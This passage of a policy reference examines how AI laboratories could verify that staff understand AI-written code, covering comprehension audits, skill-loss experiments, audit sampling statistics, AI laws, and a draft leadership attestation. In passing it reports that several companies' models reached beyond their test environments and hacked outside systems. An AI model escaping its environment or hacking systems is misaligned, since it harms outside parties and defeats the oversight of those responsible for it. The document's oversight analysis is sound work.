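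Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. Lin and colleagues suggest testing software engineers without AI by having them explain which conditions the program must always satisfy, diagnose a planted bug, give their reasoning before extending the code, or trace the causes of a past incident. They do not expect engineers to remember programming syntax or do all the work by hand.

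Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below a critical level, because the AI makes up for people's ignorance until something unusual happens. They don't give a number for that level or present an experiment that locates it. Their argument is plausible, but their graph of the collapse is an illustration rather than a plot of data, and oversight might instead get worse gradually. Anyone who sets a pass mark today is therefore making a judgment. Accountants also use judgment when they decide how serious a control weakness is, but they have agreed definitions and years of practice to draw on.

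A laboratory that finds a team below the threshold has options besides training. Lin and colleagues suggest changing how people work with the AI, narrowing what each person oversees, or moving responsibility to someone able to exercise it. They object to holding people accountable for systems their employer has made impossible for them to understand.

### What happens when AI writes the code

The best available experiments suggest that people often don't gain a good understanding of AI-written code just by supervising the work, which is a reason to test their understanding.

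In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. One group had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, while the other had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, worth 27 points, on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors.

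Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily be due to chance.

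The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need when they check an AI's code. The programmers without AI had more practice at this because they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to work out the causes themselves.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal.

| How programmers used the AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
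|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

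These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. But some people let the AI write their code and still understood it. A manager who saw only the finished code could not distinguish them from the people who had delegated everything.

The experiment measured how well people learned an unfamiliar tool in about an hour, not how well they understood a system they were responsible for. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the latter. In that study, 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an AI agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students did not know that they would then have to answer questions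 about their own code.

The agent's users built games that met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. Among these users, students with weak programming knowledge produced code as accurate as everyone else's but understood it less.

Students who used the agent did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not on questions about how the website would change if someone altered a piece of code. Those questions are the most like asking Knight's engineers about the flag. Supervising an agent may harm this kind of understanding less, but each student answered at most three such questions, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

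Students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. Each of these groups had only six or seven students, and those who approved file by file had also known more at the start. Even so, they scored below the chatbot users' average. If the same holds for professionals, requiring engineers to approve every change would not ensure that they understand the result.

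Working programmers reported a similar loss in the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026). They said that when they used AI, they had less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. They reported almost no change in finding and fixing bugs. This is compatible with Shen and Tamkin's findings, because people can spend as much time on bugs as before and be worse at finding them.

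None of this research took place inside an AI laboratory, where engineers are more experienced and have months to learn a system, but also have far more code to learn.

### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues would examine a team much as a university examines a doctoral candidate. Expert auditors first learn about the laboratory's systems and follow its projects. They then choose a contribution, such as the new duplicate-removal program, and study its code, specifications and experiment records without telling the team. If they go ahead, they call a meeting at short notice. The laboratory proposes who should attend, but the auditors can summon anyone who played a material role.

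The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. Staff may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or generate answers. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They repeat the answers in their own words to check that they have understood, then ask follow-up questions. The aim is to establish what the team knew when it approved the work, so staff must say if an answer depends on something they learned later.

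| Grade | What the auditors found | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone could answer adequately on every important aspect | Nothing, though the auditors may make recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a noncritical part, or one caused by a recent departure | Close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | A critical gap, or a general lack of understanding of something important | Pause all releases that depend on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team closes the gap |

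A team that fails to hold the meeting in time faces the same pause. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Managers are not allowed to punish individuals for a poor result, because staff who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built a system that compares versions of a model and automatically sends the best one to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the leader says the system excludes it. A colleague opens the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs,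 so a run that broke down could be ranked best. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though every change had passed its tests and had a reviewer.

In the other case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer can list the possible causes but can't justify leaving out the first result, and never entered the problem in the bug tracker. The team passes because the engineer understands what happened and what remains unknown. Bodkin and colleagues want the grade to measure only comprehension, which keeps its meaning clear. But a reader of an attestation could easily, and wrongly, take this pass to mean that the engineer's work was sound.

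Nobody has reported a trial of comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, with no binding consequences. Two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes, and one criterion for success is that their grades agree at least 90% of the time. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting introducing the auditors to the laboratory. If the auditors found no gaps in the staff's understanding, the pilot could not show whether there were none or the audit had missed them.

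### What a sample of audits can prove

A laboratory produces too many contributions to audit them all. If auditors choose contributions at random, their chance of finding at least one failure depends on how many they audit (n) and the share that would fail (f).

Chance of at least one failure: 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

17 audits, 25% would fail: 1 − 0.75¹⁷ = 99%

17 audits, 5% would fail: 1 − 0.95¹⁷ = 58%

Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to work out how many audits a laboratory needs.

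| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They regard 17 audits a quarter as a modest budget, and it is enough to reveal a widespread loss of understanding. But a leader about to sign an attestation needs to know how much it proves if the auditors found no failures. To find out, we can calculate how high the failure rate could be before the chance of finding no failures fell below 5%.

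Highest plausible failure rate after n clean audits: 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

17 clean audits: 1 − 0.05^(1/17) = 16%

59 clean audits: 1 − 0.05^(1/59) = 5%

After 17 audits without a failure, the leader can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 16%, so teams might still be unable to explain as many as one contribution in six. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 audits without a failure, or roughly 2,700 auditor hours at the pilot's rate of about 45 hours per audit.

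The calculation assumes that audit results are independent, and whether they are depends on how the auditors choose contributions. Suppose a laboratory has 20 teams of equal output, and 5 of them understand nothing they have produced, so the failure rate is 25%. If the auditors draw 17 contributions at random from the whole laboratory, they will almost certainly catch at least one of these 5 teams. If they save time by picking 4 teams at random and auditing four or five contributions from each, their chance of catching one is only 72%, because extra audits of a good team reveal little about the others.

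The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every failure they meet. If they recognize only half, 17 clean audits are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 32%. The record of financial audits is discouraging, since auditors gave favorable opinions on controls at about two-thirds of the companies that later had to restate their accounts.

Audits that the auditors choose because something looks wrong should find more failures, but they are weak evidence about the laboratory as a whole, so their results need separate reporting. Auditors may also decide after some preparation that a meeting is unnecessary. That decision should not count as a pass, and Bodkin and colleagues require the meeting to go ahead when the auditors picked the contribution at random.

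Sampling is the wrong method for the most important systems. A 5% failure rate could be harmless if the failures were all in minor internal tools, or very serious if they included the main training code. Auditors should examine every system that an attestation names and audit the rest at random.

### Objections to testing understanding

Staff may need to understand AI-written systems even if AI keeps getting more reliable, though some people doubt this. Lin and colleagues argue that reliability makes people less prepared for the rare serious failure, because they get less practice at finding and fixing errors. Bodkin and colleagues add that nobody has shown AI review to be an adequate substitute for staff understanding. These arguments are strongest for systems where an error would be serious and other tests might miss it, and they do not justify an engineer spending a week on a script that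 draws charts.

Teams may rehearse for an audit. Auditors can counter this by giving short notice, comparing answers with records from the time of the work, and asking questions that aren't on their list, as in the case of the training run that stopped early. Some cramming may be useful, since engineers who study their system the night before do learn something about it. But if teams learn their systems only after the auditors call, a run of passes is no evidence that staff understand the contributions that nobody audited.

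A pilot could test the audit by having the auditors examine some engineers who had spent only two days studying another team's system. If the auditors could not tell these engineers apart from the people who had built the system, the audit would not be measuring understanding. Including people known to lack that understanding would also help with the pilot's main weakness.

Staff may also break the rule against using AI. In an early trial, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to confirm that participants complied. A face-to-face meeting would be easier to police than an online task, but an auditor who questions engineers over a video call should expect some of them to use AI during the call.

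Even honest answers can mislead, because people mistake fluency for understanding. A confident engineer may describe a system smoothly, while a nervous colleague, or one working in a second language, struggles to describe one they know thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to make allowances for this and give people time. It would be safer to rely less on spoken explanations. An auditor can ask an engineer to predict what the duplicate-removal program will do with ten unusual documents, then run the program to check. Or the auditor can plant a bug, as Lin and colleagues suggest, and see whether the team finds it.

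These tests have right answers, so speaking well doesn't determine who passes. They work best for checking whether engineers understand the code. An expert still has to assess an engineer's reasons for a choice, or judgment of whether an experiment was convincing, and it matters more there that two auditors would give the same grade.

Auditors may also rely too much on AI, because they have only a few days to understand a large system that an AI model can summarize in minutes. If the summary contains the same mistake as the team's explanation, perhaps because the same model produced both, the auditor will mark the wrong answer correct. Bodkin and colleagues allow auditors to prepare with AI but require them to run the meeting and justify the grade from their own understanding. A review board would look for signs that auditors were relying on AI too heavily.

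That rule has the same weakness as the attestation, since someone has to check whether the auditors understand the system. Running the code helps here too, because the program's behavior doesn't depend on anyone's summary of it. The auditors could also choose a small but important part of each system, such as the rule that decides which documents to delete, and read it line by line without AI before they meet the team.

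## What AI laws and company commitments now ask leaders to sign

No AI law now in force appears to require a laboratory's leader to sign a statement that staff understand the systems AI has built for them. Most of these laws require the company to publish a safety plan and follow it. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer's signature, but the governor vetoed it. A more recent federal draft would require a signature from an outside verifier but not from the company's executives.

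### The officer's statement in California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required the developer of a very large AI model to send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance every year, signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's release or its first use for anything beyond training and testing.

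The statement had to assess how much serious harm the model could cause and the risk that the company's safety plan would fail to prevent that harm even if staff followed the plan. It also had to describe how the signer had verified compliance, including what the signer had read, what tests supported the statement, and how to contact any outsiders the signer had relied on.

The Sarbanes-Oxley certification doesn't include a description of how the officer checked, so it reads the same however careful the officer was. SB 1047 would have required that description, so careful and careless officers would have had to file different accounts, and an investigator could have checked each one against emails and test records.

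From 2026, an outside auditor would also have examined each developer's compliance and internal controls every year, and the lead auditor would have signed the report. The safety plan would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The compliance rules did not cover whether staff understood their systems. An officer could have described any tests of engineers' understanding, but would not have had to explain why there were none.

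An earlier version of the California bill would have required the signer to certify compliance to a new state office under penalty of perjury. The version that passed the Legislature dropped the reference to perjury and had no separate penalty for the signer. The company could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with $300 million in computing costs, the maximum would have been $30 million, then $90 million. But those penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. A false statement that led to no such harm or threat would mostly have exposed the company to a court order and legal costs.

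### Laws that require only a company statement

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after technology groups and some of California's members of Congress opposed it, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. In September 2025 he signed a narrower successor, SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

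Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance for carrying it out. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require an executive to certify compliance or an auditor to check it. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The company pays the fine, so a chief executive who never asked what staff understand risks little personally.

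New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also puts its duties on the company. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could ask engineers to explain how a safeguard works, as an accountant does in a walkthrough, and would learn something about how well they understand it.

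The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about who does what. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that make the most capable models agree to assign responsibility for serious risks at several levels. For example, a board committee might oversee the risks, individual executives manage them, and internal auditors check the work. Signing the code commits the company, but no executive has to certify the results personally.

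The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, also required companies to take measures to give staff who work with AI systems "a sufficient level of AI literacy". This is closer to a rule about what staff know than the state laws are. But literacy means general competence with AI, so an engineer could have it and still be unable to explain the laboratory's training code.

### A federal draft in which the verifier signs

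In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026) proposed checks on large AI developers in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to examine it every six months.

The verifier would judge whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. Its report would have to identify any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" in compliance. The draft uses the vocabulary of Sarbanes-Oxley here but doesn't define a material weakness. The verifier's lead partner would sign a certification that the report is accurate and complete, that the verifier is qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed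 the regulations.

Within 30 days, the developer would send the government a report on the findings and its planned response, along with the verifier's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. No executive would have to sign for the developer. A material misrepresentation in this report could cost the company up to $1 million, and each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. If a court treated an uncorrected statement as a continuing violation, leaving it uncorrected for 90 days could cost up to $90 million.

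The draft also covers statements that go out of date, a serious problem for anyone vouching for systems that AI agents keep rewriting. If new information invalidates an earlier finding or makes part of the developer's report inaccurate, the verifier has seven days to tell the government, and the developer then has seven days to respond. An officer certifying under Sarbanes-Oxley would often address such a change in the next periodic report.

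The draft addresses human understanding in its definition of "AI interpretability" as how well people can understand, explain and evaluate what a model does. That definition guides the federal center's research and standards. It concerns the model's internal workings, which nobody fully understands, and does not require developers to test their staff. However, verifiers would have a right to timely access to a developer's personnel, records and systems. A verifier could use that right to conduct something like a comprehension audit, if reasonably necessary for its review.

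| Instrument | Status | What the company's side signs or publishes | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yearly compliance statement signed by the technology chief or someone more senior | Yearly audit signed by the lead auditor |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Company framework and reports | No compulsory audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Company framework and incident reports | Incident reports go to the state |
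| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties fall on the company | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | Company signs up to the code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Company report after each examination | Licensed verifier every six months, whose lead partner signs |

The draft would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could displace parts of the three state laws that have passed. That ban and the new federal duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

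### Verifiers paid by the companies they check

Under the draft, the developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. Public companies also pay their auditors, and the record of that arrangement is mixed. Rice and Weber found that companies that paid their auditor a lot for other services were less likely to report weak controls. A developer could similarly look for a verifier known for being easy to please.

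Obernolte and Trahan try to limit this through licensing. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources, show they are independent of the AI industry, and commit in advance to a method of assessment. The government would have to revoke the license of any verifier that lost its independence or had approved models that turned out not to be safe enough.

That last rule gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful before they approve a model, but a weaker reason to be candid afterwards. A verifier that discovers its own mistake has seven days to report it, and the report could be evidence for revoking its license. Similarly, in Rice and colleagues' study, companies that had admitted weak controls fared worse when their accounts turned out to be wrong. The draft would work better if a prompt correction counted in the verifier's favor.

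Verifiers would also face less risk from lawsuits than auditors do. The draft makes a licensed verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it examined, unless the claim is for a death or serious injury and the claimant proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take on the work, because damages from a single catastrophe could exceed their assets. But with immunity this broad, a verifier's main incentive to be honest would be keeping its license.

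Alternatively, the government could assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The draft already allows the federal center to charge large developers fees to cover its own costs, so a levy would not be a big change. A developer could no longer reward a lenient verifier with repeat business. But a government office would have to match verifiers to highly specialized work, and it might assign a developer someone who couldn't follow the code.

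### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six technology executives and President Donald Trump signed a short statement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

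The commitment calls for four layers of control, similar to the structure Sarbanes-Oxley requires for company accounts. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the commitment's wording.

| Layer in the accord | Closest part of the Sarbanes-Oxley system | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Internal controls and disclosure controls, which officers certify | How to judge the controls, and who vouches that they exist |
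| An internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed | Management's own testing and yearly assessment | How serious a failure must be before the company tells anyone outside |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Auditor attestation under PCAOB standards | Who qualifies, what to test and whether to publish the result |
| An independent board committee that oversees this work and receives the reports | The audit committee, which hires and oversees the auditor | Whether the committee chooses the outside assessor and sets its pay |

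An officer who certifies a report under Sarbanes-Oxley makes claims about what the company has already done, and those claims can be false on the day of signing. The six executives instead promised to set up controls. If a company never does so, its leader has broken a promise but has not necessarily made a false statement.

The accord carries no penalty. Mascellino reported that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

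Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, identified the weakest point in the third layer: the accord does not define who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, give it a narrow scope, and publish a favorable report. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality.

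Schellman sells AI assessments, so Desai has an interest in rules that favor accredited firms. The criticism still holds up, because Sarbanes-Oxley had to address the same problem. The Act bars a company's auditor from designing its financial information systems or keeping its books, and created the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work. The accord has no such rules, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Wheeler (2026) objects more broadly in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get.

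The second and third layers both involve checking whether controls are "operating as intended", which requires someone who knows what the controls are supposed to do. If an AI system wrote a laboratory's monitoring software and nobody there can explain it, the internal team can confirm that the software runs but will struggle to say whether it catches what it should. An outside assessor could reasonably report this as a failure of the control, but the quoted wording doesn't require the assessor to look for it.

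The board committee could still be valuable. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In such a case, the warnings had already reached executives, so better procedures for passing them upward would not have helped much. A committee that received the warnings directly could have asked the executives what they planned to do about them.

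### Approvals in the laboratories' own policies

AI lab leaders already sign off on important decisions under their companies' safety policies. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a senior officer responsible for the policy had the final say on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee had the final say on releasing a model, after advice from an internal safety group.

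These approvals show who is responsible for a decision, which is useful after an accident, but they are not factual claims. A leader who approves a release without asking whether anyone understands the training code may have made a bad decision, but has not stated anything an investigator could prove false. For the approval to be evidence of understanding, the leader would also have to sign a statement of the facts behind it, such as which engineers had explained the code and to whom.

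### What Anthropic's officers would sign after a listing

If Anthropic sells its shares to the public, its leaders will have to sign statements with legal consequences, starting with the registration statement. US law requires the chief executive, the finance and accounting chiefs and a majority of directors to sign it before the sale. If it contains a material misstatement, investors can sue the signers. For most of the document, signers can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. This test is stricter than the "based on my knowledge" standard in a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, because a signer who asked no questions would usually fail it.

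The Sarbanes-Oxley duties would apply in stages. The dates below assume that Anthropic lists in December 2026, includes third-quarter accounts in its registration statement, and uses the calendar year as its financial year.

| Duty | When it would begin |
|---|---|
| Officers' certifications under Sections 302 and 906, and the evaluation of disclosure controls | With the annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027 |
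| Management's assessment of internal control over financial reporting | With the annual report for 2027, due in early 2028 |
| The auditor's opinion on those controls | Also early 2028, unless the SEC adopts its proposed five-year exemption |

Listing a few weeks later could delay the auditor's opinion until early 2029, because the SEC requires that opinion only from companies that have filed reports for at least twelve months by the end of the financial year. OpenAI's officers would have none of these duties for now. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu.

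The early start for disclosure controls matters most for staff understanding. These controls are the procedures that bring reportable information to top officers in time. Judge Engelmayer's ruling in the SolarWinds case casts doubt on whether accounting controls extend to a company's technical systems. Disclosure controls can cover technical problems, but only those the company has to tell investors about.

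Suppose an internal review at Anthropic examines 20 important pieces of AI-written training code and finds that nobody can adequately explain 6 of them. No securities rule requires companies to report that figure. Officers and their lawyers would have to decide whether the finding mattered to a reasonable investor and whether it fell under an existing requirement, such as the duty to describe major risks. They might conclude that it met both tests if the 6 pieces affected the main model, but not if they were minor tools.

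The finding could also make one of the company's earlier statements misleading. In a 2024 case involving Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court held that a company does not break the main rule against misleading investors by silence alone, but can break it by making statements that are misleading because they leave out facts. Anthropic told investors in November that it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of leading models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. An investor could take this to mean that people at Anthropic still understand what Claude builds. If the company repeated the statement after learning that its staff often don't, its officers would have good reason to add an explanation before certifying the report.

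Even then, the explanation might be one sentence warning that staff may not fully understand AI-written systems. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a milder warning about staff would hardly stand out. Google has filed certified reports since it went public in 2004, now through its parent company, Alphabet, yet Bodkin and colleagues found no leading laboratory that publishes a measure of staff understanding. Going public would give Anthropic's officers a reason to ask whether staff understand these systems, but investors probably wouldn't see the answer.

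### METR's correction of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports about its models. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on the danger of AI automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a less extreme possibility, that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one under review, which is a reason to be wary of asking staff how well they understand something.

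METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and planned to review it again if the changes affected its opinion. METR's conclusions covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. An attestation about AI-built systems could become outdated in the same way while readers were still discussing it.

Anthropic's next report, in August, had 186 pages of mostly new material. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomed how much it revealed, including alarming details that the company did not have to disclose, but had to presume that Anthropic had not left out the worst. In November, METR concluded that the August report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on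 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

Five days after METR published that estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing does not prove that METR's work prompted the announcement.

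METR corrected Anthropic's statement within about three months, whereas a false financial certification may go undetected for years. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take much of the correction on trust. The correction also had no automatic consequences. By contrast, when a company restates its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive can lose a year's bonus. Under SB 53, California could in principle investigate whether a risk report was materially misleading, but a company that had made a reasonable estimate in good faith would have a defense.

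METR could estimate the pace of research largely from data. An outsider would also have to question staff to correct a statement about what they understand, and a laboratory that controls access to them can refuse.

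## Drafting an understanding attestation for laboratory leaders

An engineer who spends a week studying AI-written code that already works produces nothing new that week, and a manager who allows this may miss a deadline. Requiring the head of the laboratory to sign a statement about what staff understand would give one person with power over budgets and deadlines a reason to ask what staff know, pay someone to test them and keep a record of the answers.

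The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (2019) made this argument about aircraft, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's chief executive had to certify the company's accounts, but only lower-level engineers and managers helped certify that the aircraft was safe. The essay cites a 2006 survey in which 68% of auditors said certification had improved the integrity of financial reporting. A company director in a similar survey said "now the CEO also wants a good audit." These are only opinions, and auditors have an interest in the rule, but the director describes the effect a laboratory would want.

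The essay also answers the complaint that a chief executive can't judge hundreds of technical tests. It points out that no chief executive can check every bookkeeping entry either, and that Boeing's chief executive had a degree in aerospace engineering. This answer works better for aircraft than for what engineers know, because aircraft tests produce measurements. At a laboratory, someone would have to record what the engineers know before the leader could rely on it.

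Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified them more and were less inclined to trust automation blindly. A laboratory leader would be answering for what other people know, so this effect would depend on whether the leader's questions reached the engineers.

### Objections to a signature

Nobody can honestly certify something that has no agreed measure. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe the same difficulty with AI companies' published safety plans. If a commitment is vague enough to fit almost any conduct, checking it becomes a box-ticking exercise. OpenAI's first plan called its risk thresholds "speculative", and a reviewer of such a plan may have to report that nobody can tell whether the company complied.

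This objection defeats a general statement such as "our staff understand our systems". It has less force against a statement that specifies the systems, the questions staff had to answer, and the results. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each vague commitment into yes-or-no checks. For example, a promise to keep a model's safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release could become two named monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. This is harder for understanding, because a team can hold every meeting and still not know what its code does. Comprehension audits would test understanding directly, but nobody has tried them, so a laboratory should run a pilot before anyone attaches penalties to the result.

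The signer could also become a scapegoat. The researcher M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that their audit's rules, including a ban on retaliation, prevent this, but those rules protect engineers and not the leader. However, the leader does control the causes of the problem, including how many AI agents the laboratory runs, how much time staff have to study their output, and whether a release can wait. A greater danger is that the leader would pass the blame down by making every engineer certify that they understand their own system. An attestation should rest on examiners' results instead of these sub-certifications.

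The paperwork could also take up time that staff need for studying. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, accepts that auditors cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal auditor might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. But the examinations take little staff time. At the rate Bodkin and colleagues expect for their pilot, 34 audits would take about 230 hours, less than 0.1% of the working time of 500 engineers in a quarter. Studying the code would take far longer, but the attestation is meant to make staff do that.

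Finally, competition puts pressure on leaders to sign regardless of the evidence. A laboratory that admits a gap in its staff's understanding may lose weeks to a rival that set itself an easy test. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so one careless company can lower the standard for others. They also suggest that published reviews could reduce the pressure to race by showing each company that its rivals are taking precautions. This would work only if the companies trusted the reviewer.

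Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest remedy is a legal requirement that binds all competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has committed to letting them test what staff understand. A voluntary attestation is worth trying, although a laboratory may stop honoring it the first time an honest answer would delay an important model.

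### A model text

The following text is this reference's own illustration. No regulator or laboratory has adopted it.

> **Understanding attestation for the quarter ended June 30.** This statement covers the systems in List A, in the versions we were running on June 30. List A includes every AI-built system that trains, tests, monitors or secures our most capable models. Staff "understand" a system if, for every important part of it, at least one of the people responsible can explain without AI what it does, why we built it that way, how it can fail and what our tests of it found. This does not mean that anyone can explain the inner workings of an AI model. Examiners independent of the teams tested this by June 30. List B gives how they chose what to examine, how many examinations they held, and every result. I have read their report on each failure. List C describes every gap that I know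 of or would have found through reasonable inquiry, who must close it, and by when. A gap is major if it leaves a reasonable possibility that staff would miss a serious error in a List A system. I have given this statement, the examiners' reports and any evidence that contradicts them to the board's oversight committee and the outside assessor. *Sign one:* (a) On the basis of this inquiry, I certify that staff understood every List A system on June 30, apart from the minor gaps in List C. (b) I acknowledge that staff did not understand the List A systems marked in List C. We have paused every release that depends on them.

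Without the list in clause 1, a leader could decide after an accident that the statement had never covered the system that failed. The clause uses the word "every" so that the laboratory cannot leave out its most confusing system. It also specifies the version, because agents may rewrite a system the following week.

The definition in clause 2 follows the depth that Bodkin and colleagues require for comprehension audits. For AI-written code, their grading guide adds a useful test of whether staff can say what they asked for and how it differs from what they received. The last sentence of the clause keeps the leader from claiming knowledge that nobody in the field has.

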